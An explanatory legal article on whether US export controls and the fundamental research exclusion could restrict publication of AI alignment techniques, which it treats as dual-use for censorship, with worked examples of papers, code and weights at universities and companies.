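# Can the law stop alignment research from being published? Export controls, the encryption cases and the fundamental research exclusion

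## What is being restricted, and why anyone would restrict it

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain items are sent to another country. Most cover goods such as weapons, machine tools and computer chips. In the United States they also cover information, and they can apply to a conversation between two people in the same building. AI alignment is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence model behave as its developer intends.

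Alignment researchers have described their main methods in open papers, which a government that wants to stop a chatbot from discussing its critics can also read. Export law is one of the few ways the United States can already limit the spread of unclassified technical knowledge. In the 1990s, the US government used it to require researchers to get licences for encryption code, and some of them sued.

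### How information becomes an export

The main statute for civilian items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" as including the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A manual can therefore need a licence even if the machine it describes is never exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, implements the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian uses and military, terrorist or law-enforcement uses. The information can take almost any form. The Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Definitions* page, which reprints the EAR's wording, lists blueprints, formulae, manuals and spoken communications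 as examples.

Military items fall under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers under the Arms Export Control Act (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2022). The ITAR's counterpart to "technology" is "technical data", which means information required to design, make, operate or repair a defence article. The definition excludes information in the public domain and general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities (eCFR, *§ 120.33 Technical data*). A method for training a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious place among defence articles, so the EAR matters more here, although the State Department once put encryption software on its munitions list.

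The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" to include any transmission out of the United States, so an email to a colleague in Toronto counts. The definition also covers a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The deemed export rule applies to source code, which people write and read, but not to object code, which has been translated for a machine to run. A release can happen through speech, writing or a look at a screen, and a primer in JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* mentions the office breakroom and the shared screen on a video call.

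If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a co-worker who holds only French citizenship, US law treats this as an export to France. The EAR uses the listener's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, counts every country where the listener has held either. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, so explaining the process to them is not an export.

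Most exports need no licence, and an exporter checks in stages whether one is required. The exporter first establishes whether the item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 5D002, the entry for encryption software, the 5 is the broad category, the D is the type of product and the last three digits identify the entry. An item under BIS's jurisdiction that matches no entry is labelled EAR99. According to BIS's *Classify your item*, EAR99 items can usually be exported without a licence, unless they are going to a restricted user, use or destination.

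Two exclusions keep most academic work outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The published exclusion, in section 734.7, covers most technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on. The fundamental research exclusion, in section 734.8, covers research results that the researchers intend and are free to publish.

The ordinary rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict selective sharing far more than open publication. A team that posts a method on an open website has generally published it, and the EAR no longer applies, but a team that emails an unpublished method to one engineer abroad has exported it and may have needed a licence. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* warns researchers that posting something online does not automatically free it from the rules. For certain encryption software, putting the code where people abroad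 can download it is itself an export. A control on publishing alignment techniques would have to widen that kind of exception.

### What an alignment technique is

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by training on an enormous quantity of it. At that stage it may answer a question, ignore it or write more questions like it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) lists three ways developers can intervene, deepest first. They can filter the text before training, so that the model never learns certain things. They can train the finished model further to change how it responds. Or they can leave the model unchanged and surround it with hidden instructions and filters that block some answers.

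The best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, belongs to the second group. People read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much the readers would favour an answer and give it a score. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the readers preferred a polite refusal whenever someone asked how to build a bomb, the chatbot will come to refuse. The same procedure would train it to refuse questions about an election if the readers had preferred that.

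Collecting human preferences is slow, and newer methods replace much of it with written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises its draft answers against a list of principles and rewrites them, and the resulting preferences replace human ones in later training. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment teaches a model to reason through a written policy before it answers. Ball and Hackemann point out that editing such rules takes less technical work than gathering new preferences and retraining a reward model. This makes it easier for a safety team to fix a gap in its rules, and also for an official to have a new list of forbidden topics added.

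### The case for restriction

Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods dual-use because the methods don't depend on the subject matter or on whose intentions the model is made to follow. Their main evidence comes from China. Drawing on earlier reporting, they describe a regulator that requires companies to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

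Chinese technical guidance covers both safety and political refusals. The 2024 version of National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* names more than 30 risks, some of which, such as leaks of personal data, would be on any country's list. It also includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* notes that the 2024 document also told developers to watch for models that could help create biological or chemical weapons, but the draft of the later national standard dropped that reference. ChinaTalk interprets political censorship as the standard's main priority.

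The published technique has been used in at least one prominent product. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on human preferences under state-imposed constraints. Other researchers later reduced the resulting censorship by retraining R1 on factual answers to the questions it had avoided, and the retrained versions reasoned about as well as the original.

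Alignment training doesn't account for all the censorship in Chinese chatbots, though. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, lists the training text and filters applied afterwards as other possible sources. Ball and Hackemann themselves cite journalists who watched another Chinese model, Yi-large, finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which suggests a separate filter. The dual-use argument is right that alignment methods can be used to censor, but it is harder to say how much censorship depends on them.

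Ball and Hackemann want outside audits, tests that reveal what a model suppresses, competition between models, and researchers who think harder about misuse. They do not ask for a publication ban or for alignment research to stop. The proposals to restrict research come from writers who worry instead that AI itself may become catastrophically dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit some research that advances AI capabilities. It cites the deemed export rule as a precedent and suggests that governments begin with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme for classifying AI research in the way nuclear secrets are classified, partly to keep it from malicious actors. An export control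 on alignment techniques would apply this kind of restriction to the problem Ball and Hackemann describe.

According to Mark and Scher, secrecy has worked at least once, in nuclear physics. In 1940 physicists outside Germany, led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold papers voluntarily. One withheld paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. German scientists mismeasured the same property and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But the physicists withheld a particular result before anyone had published it, whereas human-preference training has been in the open literature since 2017, so a restriction now could only cover refinements.

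It would also be hard to draft, because an ECCN describes an item by its nature and technical parameters, and a method for refusing weapons questions has the same parameters as a method for refusing political ones. A rule that covered methods for refusing political questions would also cover methods for refusing weapons questions, unless it depended on who receives the method or what they do with it. The purpose does not fit the statute neatly either. Congress allowed export controls where an item would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or where a control would significantly further US foreign policy. Concern about censorship abroad fits the foreign-policy ground much better than the military one.

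Mark and Scher, who are sympathetic to controls, conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a government ban or licence requirement that applies before speech takes place rather than a punishment afterwards. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

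### The case for publication

Those who want alignment work published openly argue that secrecy would make AI less safe. One demonstration can show that a model is able to do something, but to support a claim that it will never do something, other people need to try to make it happen, and they cannot try without knowing how the model was built and tested. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, asks for transparent methods and independent verification, and finds the field short of both. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and had a single coder, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, if outside checking is this rare while the law leaves researchers free to publish, a licence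 requirement could hardly make it more common. For hazardous findings, Navaie proposes graded levels of disclosure rather than full openness.

Openness also gives researchers tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, points to Gemma Scope, a public set of tools for examining what happens inside a model. The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* adds that researchers prefer to publish and will go elsewhere if they cannot, and that open work lets safety methods improve faster. The essay relies on separating research that makes models more powerful, which developers might keep private, from research that makes them safe, which everyone can share. That separation is harder to defend if, as Ball and Hackemann argue, safety research can itself be misused.

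In computer security, disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because a company can patch the flaw once it knows about it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, caution against assuming the same of AI research, because the balance varies from field to field. Their caution applies with some force here, since the citizens of a censoring state cannot patch the only chatbot they are allowed to use.

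### A team with four things to release

"Alignment research" is too loose a term to apply a regulation to. Suppose, as a concrete example, that a team in the United States trains a language model to follow a written rulebook, which includes a rule against helping with nerve agents. The model drafts answers to thousands of requests, checks each draft against the rules and rewrites it. It is then trained further to give answers like the rewritten ones. A censor could use the same procedure with the nerve-agent rule replaced by one about a massacre that the government denies.

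The team could release a paper that explains the procedure and reports how well it worked. A capable laboratory could rebuild the method from the paper with some effort. The team could also release the training code, which would save that effort and run just as well with somebody else's rulebook. Or it could release the model weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's architecture, make up the working model. Anyone who downloaded the weights would have a finished product, but it would follow the team's rules until someone retrained it.

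The fourth thing is practical know-how that nobody has written up, such as which rules the model tends to misread, how many refusals the training data can contain before the model starts refusing harmless requests, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Researchers keep it in notebooks, chat messages and their heads, and it reaches outsiders through phone calls, laboratory visits and job changes.

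The law may treat these four differently even though they come from one project. The paper and the know-how are both information, but of the two only the paper is intended for publication. The code is software, and the weights have had their own regulatory history since 2025.

For each of them, the reader has five questions to answer in order, because an early answer can settle the case. Do present rules control it? If an exclusion exempts it, has the team lost that exclusion, for example by giving a sponsor a veto over publication? If the team is free to release it today, could Congress or BIS change the rule? Would the courts uphold the new rule? If they did, would the rule keep the method from the governments it was aimed at?

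## Checking whether a finished paper, its code and its weights are controlled today

Authors can check whether current rules control a finished piece of research by answering four questions in order. Could the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover the item? Does it count as published? Does it belong to one of the few categories that stay controlled after publication? If it is unpublished, does any entry on the Commerce Control List describe it? For most alignment papers, no further checks are needed once the paper is online. Code that contains encryption needs an additional check, and authors have to compare unpublished weights with the control list.

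The rules last changed on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect. It is an interim final rule, which binds at once while BIS is still collecting comments. It amends ten parts of the EAR, including part 734, which contains the published exclusion, but it concerns hardware. It restricts chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, adds licence requirements for five countries where BIS fears diversion, and tightens the checks on chip factories. BIS's summary mentions no change to the treatment of published information.

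Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h), which extends US jurisdiction to certain advanced computing items made abroad. The rule also removed the control list entry for AI model weights. The published exclusion appears to stand, since the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it read in August 2026, was last amended in April 2024. Comments on the interim rule are open until 19 January 2027 and BIS may revise it afterwards, so a team about to release something should read the current text.

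### Whether the EAR reach the work at all

The initial scope of the EAR, set out in section 734.3(a) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, covers every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain US components or derive from US technology. The team with the written rulebook works in the United States, so its paper, code, weights and notes all fall within this initial scope. If a collaborator takes the unpublished code home to Toronto, the EAR still apply because the code is of US origin.

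Being subject to the EAR is not the same as needing a licence, and section 734.2 includes an explicit warning against confusing the two.

Section 734.3(b) then excludes several classes of item. It leaves munitions to the State Department and certain nuclear technology to the Department of Energy. It excludes printed books, newspapers and periodicals. It also excludes information and software that are published or result from fundamental research, along with patents, non-proprietary descriptions of systems, and a few narrower categories.

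Two of the narrower categories are useful for know-how that nobody has written up. A professor on the team can teach the method, including tricks left out of the paper, in a course listed in the university's catalogue, and the lecture is not a deemed export even if foreign students attend. Team members who help write a technical standard can share technology that matches no control list entry, as long as the standard is published or they intend it to be.

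Some of the information in a paper may not meet the EAR's definition of "technology", and a note to section 734.3 puts such information outside the regulations. A table showing how often the model refused harmless requests probably does not meet the definition. The description of the training procedure is more likely to meet it, because another laboratory could use it to develop a model, so the team has to rely on publication to put that part outside the regulations.

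### What counts as published

Under section 734.7(a), unclassified technology or software counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The eCFR text gives a non-exhaustive list of examples: subscriptions available to anyone who wants the information, open libraries, unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can attend, and posting on a public website. The team need not notify BIS or wait for a journal to accept the paper before posting it, so the paper stops being subject to the EAR on the day it appears on an open preprint server.

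Section 734.7(a)(5) covers a manuscript before publication. Authors may send it to co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, organisers of open conferences, and researchers conducting fundamental research, provided the authors intend the information to become public if the journal or conference accepts it. The co-authors, editors and reviewers may be foreign. The provision also covers datasets, formulae, images, algorithms and any "other representation of knowledge". The team can therefore email a draft and the accompanying prompts to a co-author in Shanghai, which would otherwise be an export.

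Because the test is what the authors intend when they send the manuscript, a later rejection should not turn an email they have already sent into an export. If the team then gives up on publication and decides to keep the method as a trade secret, the provision does not protect emails that share it after that. The provision also does not cover sending the manuscript to a prospective investor or a customer abroad, because they are not reviewers.

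An article can count as published even if a journal charges for it, because anyone can buy it. But a report that members of a forum can download for free is not published if the organisers choose who may join, or if members must promise not to pass it on. Workshops can raise the same problem, and Stony Brook University advises researchers that closed or invitation-only sessions may need a separate review.

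Sharing a method before publication can require an export licence, even if the paper is published later. Suppose a team member emails the method to an engineer at a foreign company in March and the team posts the paper in June. Unless the engineer was one of the recipients covered by section 734.7(a)(5), the team exported unpublished technology in March. Whether it needed a licence depends on the control list and on who the engineer works for.

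The rules are less clear about who is entitled to publish. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* advises that information under the EAR can become publicly available through anyone who is not under a restriction such as a non-disclosure agreement. Section 734.7(a) does not explicitly state this condition. If a thief posted a company's private weights on an open website, the weights would remain subject to the EAR under the university's reading, but might not under a literal reading of "made available to the public".

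### Code and the encryption exception

Like the paper, the team's training code leaves the EAR if the team posts it in an open repository and lets anyone copy and share it. Section 734.7 has only two exceptions for work that is already public. One concerns files that a machine can use to make a gun, and the other, in section 734.7(b), concerns encryption software classified under entry 5D002.

Alignment code rarely needs encryption, but the team might want to include its test questions in the public repository while keeping them out of other developers' training data. It might then write a small program that encrypts the questions and decrypts them with a key. If that program meets the technical description in 5D002, the team has to follow the encryption rules for it.

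Under section 734.17 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, posting controlled encryption code where people abroad can download it is an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires a licence for every destination except Canada, although most encryption products can use a standing licence exception.

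BIS says it controls encryption software because the software can encrypt, not because of any information it conveys. That reasoning might apply to working training code, but it would not apply to a paper on alignment, which performs no function when someone posts it.

Section 742.15(b) then excludes most public code from the EAR. Publicly available encryption source code is excluded if it uses standard cryptography. If it uses "non-standard cryptography", the authors must email BIS and a second official, the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, with either the code's web address or a copy. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* gives open-source developers a two-part test: the code must be publicly available, and either it must implement standard, publicly available cryptography or the authors must have sent the email.

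So if the team encrypted its test questions with a well-known published cipher, it doesn't have to email anyone. If a team member invented the cipher, the team must email either the code's web address or a copy of the code. A team that sent the address must email again only if the code moves, while a team that sent a copy must send a new one whenever it changes the cryptographic functions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance is stricter than its regulation here. *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* describes public encryption source code as outside the EAR once the author has sent the email, without distinguishing standard from non-standard cryptography. Only the regulation is binding, but a cautious team might still send the email before publishing the code.

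Published encryption object code, the compiled form of a program, is free of control only when the corresponding source code satisfies section 742.15(b). The team therefore could not rely on this route if it released the scrambler in compiled form and kept the source private. A printed book containing encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, although the same code on a disk can be. The encryption litigation of the 1990s made this difference famous.

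Licence terms can matter for ordinary code as well. Encryption source code counts as publicly available under section 742.15(b) even if a company has to pay a royalty to sell products developed from it. Section 734.7(a) has no equivalent sentence for other software. The team's training code probably still counts as published if the licence charges a fee for commercial use, since everyone can read and share the code. A "research use only" licence that forbids redistribution is much harder to fit within the section's wording.

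### Weights, and anything else the team keeps private

If anyone may download the team's weights and pass them on, the weights are published. Lawyers could argue about whether weights are software or technology, but the exclusion for published material covers both.

Many developers ask users to give a name and accept some terms on a form before downloading. A form that anyone can complete looks much like a subscription open to everyone. If the developer uses the form to turn people away, or if the terms forbid sharing the file, the release no longer fits the definition.

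If the team instead gives the weights only to chosen partners, the weights are subject to the EAR, and the team must check the control list for a matching entry. The entry for model weights, 4E091, came from a January 2025 rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, then formally withdrew it in November 2026. No entry covers alignment training as such, so the private weights, the unpublished code and the laboratory notebooks would ordinarily be EAR99.

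To check that the model refuses to help with nerve agents, the team may have compiled the correct answers that the model is supposed to withhold. A file that explains how to make a chemical weapon may well be controlled, even though the technique for training a model to refuse is not, so the team has to classify the file separately.

EAR99 items still need a licence for some recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 744 Control Policy* bans, among other things, unauthorised exports where a party to the transaction is on the US government's list of Specially Designated Nationals under certain sanctions programmes. The Bureau can also place an unlisted item in a temporary control series, numbered 0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology, while it decides on a permanent classification. The series covers only items subject to the EAR, so it could include the team's private notebooks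 but not a paper that is already public.

Inside the United States, it does matter whether private weights count as software or technology, because the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. The old entry, 4E091, classed weights as technology (the E stands for technology), and no current entry classes them as either. As long as the weights are EAR99, the team could usually give them to a foreign colleague without a licence in either case.

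Under section 734.18 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, a team with members abroad can move private files without the transfer counting as an export. The files must be unclassified, and the team must encrypt them from sender to recipient with cryptography of a specified standard and not intentionally store them in a country under a US arms embargo. This covers only transport and storage. When a foreign colleague opens a file and reads the technology in it, that counts as a release. Sending that colleague the password requires the same authorisation as sending the file if the sender knows that doing so will result in a release.

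Publishing a paper does not exempt the unpublished know-how behind it from export rules. The exclusion covers only the technology and software that the public can obtain, not the whole project. If an engineer tells a laboratory abroad which rules the model tends to misread, and that advice is in neither the paper nor the code, the engineer has exported unpublished technology. The advice is probably EAR99, so sharing it would need no licence for most recipients, but it might need one if the laboratory is on a restricted list. The team could avoid the problem by posting the advice publicly.

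A team that is still unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification. Under section 734.3(d), neither is a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. If BIS replies that code is EAR99, that does not establish that the code remains under BIS's jurisdiction after the team puts it in an open repository.

### Where the military rules are narrower

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) would matter if the team adapted its method for a weapon system. They could also matter for the file of withheld answers, because nerve agents are on the US Munitions List. The ITAR exempt information in the "public domain", which the regulatory text on CustomsMobile defines as published information generally accessible to the public. This exemption is harder to satisfy than the EAR's similar-sounding exclusion for published information.

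Under the EAR, people can make information public by any means that leaves it open to all. Under ITAR, according to the University of Nevada, Reno, information becomes public only by the means that the regulation names, or with explicit authorisation from the State Department. Both regulations recognise unlimited public release in any form, but NASA's *ITAR Definitions* states that the responsible government department must first approve the release, a condition that section 734.7 of the EAR does not contain.

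Location and type of institution also matter more under the ITAR than under the EAR. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* refers to open conferences in the United States, so a talk in Vienna would not qualify on that ground, whereas the EAR's conference provision has no geographic limit. According to NASA, the ITAR's fundamental research provision covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. The EAR's definition has no such requirement, so a company's alignment team may qualify under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

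The least settled question is whether posting material online makes it public. In a comment on a change of definition that the State Department proposed in 2015, the Export Law Blog recalled that the department had previously refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain. The University of Washington's summary of the rule now includes websites without access controls. A researcher who posts military technical data without approval, believing that this makes it public, may have committed an unlicensed export. The EAR expressly name internet posting, so the team can rely on the regulations themselves for its paper.

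### Duties that attach to people

Some restrictions apply to what a person does, whatever item is involved. They cover "US persons", who include US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, US companies, and anyone physically in the United States. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* prohibits them from providing "support" without a licence for work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, with some exceptions by country. It also prohibits unlicensed support for military-intelligence uses and users in China, Russia and several other countries.

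Support includes shipping items between foreign countries when those items are not subject to the EAR. It also includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of the listed uses or users. A US researcher hired by a Chinese military-intelligence agency to adapt a published alignment method would therefore need a licence, even if every paper and program involved was free online. BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

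Section 744.6 has an exception for published information and fundamental research, but it applies to a separate set of restrictions, on helping China and certain other countries make advanced chips. It does not cover the prohibitions on weapons and military intelligence. It would be hard to argue that posting a paper for the whole world is support, since the author performs no service for any particular agency. The argument becomes more plausible if someone from such an agency writes to ask the author about the method and the author, knowing who is asking, helps to get it working. BIS can also notify a person individually that a planned activity needs a licence.

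Sanctions, which the Treasury Department administers under separate rules, are a further limit. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even publicly available information to an embargoed country may require a licence. Running a private tutorial for an institute in such a country may be restricted even if posting the paper was not. Contractual promises, such as confidentiality terms agreed with a sponsor, also still apply after publication.

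None of these limits is aimed at censorship. Section 744.6(b) prohibits a US engineer from helping a Chinese internet company train its chatbot to refuse political questions only if the engineer knows that the work may benefit one of the listed uses or users, such as a military-intelligence agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the controls to support for foreign intelligence and military end users more generally, relying on a statute that authorises controls on US persons' activities relating to specific foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". The version of section 744.6 in force in August 2026 did not include that extension, and the bureau's summary of the November rule does not mention it.

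## How researchers keep or lose the fundamental research exclusion

A research team exchanges code, notes and half-finished results for months before it has a paper. The published exclusion covers little of this apart from manuscripts intended for a journal or conference. The fundamental research exclusion, in section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers much of the rest if the researchers are free to publish their findings.

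A team that loses the exclusion doesn't automatically need a licence, because unpublished alignment methods would ordinarily be EAR99. The exclusion would matter far more if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry for alignment techniques. A laboratory without the exclusion might then need a licence to explain its own method to a foreign employee.

### What section 734.8 protects

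The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes technology and software from the EAR if they come out of fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Paragraph (c) defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which "the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Alignment researchers ordinarily publish their main methods, but whether a particular team has accepted restrictions depends on its agreements with its sponsor and employer.

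Under paragraph (b), results are "intended to be published" to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction, so their plans matter less than their freedom to publish. The results of a failed training run therefore probably qualify if the team is free to publish them, even if it never gets round to it. Some of the unwritten know-how that the published exclusion doesn't cover may also qualify, if it came out of the research and the team is free to publish it.

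The exclusion's current wording dates from *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS had proposed to cover only "technology", and 32 commenters objected, arguing that researchers can express a finding in a programming language as well as in English. BIS added "software", so a team's training code can qualify along with its notes, but it refused to add physical goods. It also dropped the terms "basic" and "applied" research from the definition, so a team working on a commercial chatbot does not have to show that its project is basic science.

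The exclusion does not cover controlled material that someone releases to the researchers so that they can do the work. Otherwise a company could pass a controlled design to a foreign student by attaching it to a research project. BIS explained in 2016 that research falls outside the regulations because it is intended for publication, and a company that lends confidential material to a university does not intend to publish it. If the lender does intend to publish the material, it can release it to researchers conducting fundamental research under section 734.7(a)(5).

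### What ends the protection

A result loses the exclusion and becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, an institution or a company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. Suppose a team describes a training trick to a colleague in Toronto in March, intending to publish it, then decides in May to keep it as a trade secret. The March conversation was probably not an export, but the same conversation in June would be.

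Research can lose the exclusion from the start if the researchers sign a contract that lets a sponsor block publication, because they are then not free to publish, even if the sponsor never blocks anything. Only the results covered by the restriction are affected. If the sponsor can veto publication of one dataset, the rest of the project keeps the exclusion, and the dataset qualifies again once the veto expires or the sponsor gives it up.

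Limits on foreign participants are harder to classify. The definition excludes research for which the researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and these aren't limited to restrictions on publishing. For US government-funded research, a note to paragraph (b) gives examples of "specific national security controls", including a government review with the power to refuse publication, limits on showing unpublished information to foreigners, and limits on which foreigners may take part. The results still count as fundamental research if the team has satisfied every such control and is free to publish. A team can therefore keep the exclusion if it obeys a citizenship rule in a federal grant, but it may lose both the exclusion and the grant if it breaks the rule.

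Section 734.8 has no matching note for a private sponsor's clause that limits a project to US citizens. A cautious university would assume that such a clause could cost it the exclusion. A clause that only reminds researchers of export law, or of the government's power to classify, does not affect the exclusion.

### Reviews that leave the exclusion intact

Section 734.8 allows some forms of prepublication review, in which a sponsor, employer or government examines a manuscript before it may be published. A review is allowed if its only purpose is to check that the paper would not compromise patent rights, and if it causes only a temporary delay. A sponsor's review is also allowed if its only purpose is to check that the paper does not accidentally disclose proprietary information the sponsor supplied. A sponsor that can remove embarrassing results as well as its own secrets has more power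 than the provision allows.

BIS does not specify how many days a "temporary" delay can last. It had proposed that researchers must be free to publish without restriction "or delay", but removed those words after a commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their content.

Scientists at federal agencies, and at research centres the government funds to work for it, may use whatever clearance system the agency has devised. Other researchers may submit work to the government voluntarily, as some cryptographers did under a scheme that followed a 1981 recommendation. Their work still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. A team that asks for a review, receives an objection and publishes anyway cannot rely on this provision, although the exclusion for published work would normally cover the paper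 once it was online.

### The example at a university

Suppose the team with the written rulebook works at a university in California. Its members are a professor, a French postdoctoral researcher and a Chinese doctoral student. A company funds the project and lends the team an unreleased model. The contract gives the company 60 days to check each manuscript for patentable inventions and confidential details of its model.

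Both checks are permissible, so the results stay outside the EAR. The student can work on the training code, read the logs of failed runs and take a notebook of results home to Beijing.

The borrowed model is different because the company has not published it and does not intend to. Its weights are subject to the EAR when the company hands them over, but they are probably EAR99, so the company can usually share them with both foreign researchers. The team may also borrow a private file of correct answers about nerve agents, to check that the trained model withholds them. If the file contains controlled technology, the student may need a licence to open it. The professor can publish how often the model refused, but may have to keep the file on a computer the student cannot use.

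If the company's lawyers add a clause letting it withhold any result that might harm its business, the team has accepted a proprietary restriction, and everything within the clause's scope becomes subject to the EAR. If the company later gives up its veto over a particular paper, the results in that paper qualify for the exclusion again. An informal promise could have the same effect as the clause, because the definition depends on what the researchers have accepted. For example, if the professor privately agrees to leave out a training trick that the company wants for itself, the trick is no longer intended for publication.

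The university's status would not keep the project outside the EAR. BIS still presumes that university research is fundamental, but in 2016 it declined to add the presumption to the regulation because the presumption does not affect the outcome. Research that fails the test is subject to the EAR wherever it is done.

### The example at an AI company

For the same reason, a company's research can qualify. Suppose the team works for an AI company that plans to publish the rulebook method but keeps secret a cheaper way of choosing training examples. Section 734.8 applies to each piece of technology or software separately, so the rulebook method can be excluded while the selection method is subject to the EAR, even if the same engineers developed both.

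A foreign engineer in the company's California office can therefore learn the rulebook method without any export. If a colleague explains the selection method to the same engineer, that is a deemed export, but it would usually need no licence today because the method is EAR99.

The exclusion is less certain to apply when a company has not decided whether to publish a method. Suppose a manager must approve every paper and may refuse for commercial reasons. On a strict reading, the researchers are not free to publish until the manager agrees, so the method is subject to the EAR in the meantime. On a more generous reading, the company is the researcher, and it intends to publish until it decides otherwise. The note about proprietary decisions gives some support to the generous reading, since it mentions a "company" that "may decide" to restrict a result. But a company that routinely waits to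 see whether a method is valuable before deciding would struggle to show that it intended to publish from the beginning. It could reduce the doubt by approving publication at the start of a project and recording the date.

The word "ordinarily" in the definition raises a similar problem, because it could refer to what the field usually publishes or to what the company does. Alignment research qualifies under the first reading, but under the second, a laboratory that publishes one project in ten might not qualify, even for the project it publishes. The definition's mention of results shared "within the research community" fits the first reading better.

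If an employee leaked the secret selection method, its export status would be as unclear as that of stolen weights. When BIS proposed the current definition of "published" in 2015, a commenter pointed out that it did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed in its 2016 final rule, but said only that other laws deal with such cases.

### Where the exclusion came from

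Scientists and officials argued about unclassified research from early in the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), a House subcommittee in the 1950s wanted Congress to make clear that "technical data" in export law did not include unclassified scientific information. The Commerce Department changed its rules so that people could mail such information abroad if they sent it first class and had no "commercial" connections. The dispute died down as policy on trade with Communist countries relaxed in the 1960s.

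In 1976, a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how rather than on finished products. Universities had a good deal of this know-how and many foreign students. In 1981, the presidents of five universities protested against attempts to apply export rules to teaching and research. The next year, authors withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Pentagon objected.

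The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), noted that the publication of radar research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after the Second World War had been enormously useful to American universities and industry, but also to the Soviet Union.

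The Corson panel found that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had leaked through universities and open scientific communication. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), adopted that finding. It also warned that the problem might grow as universities worked more closely with government and industry.

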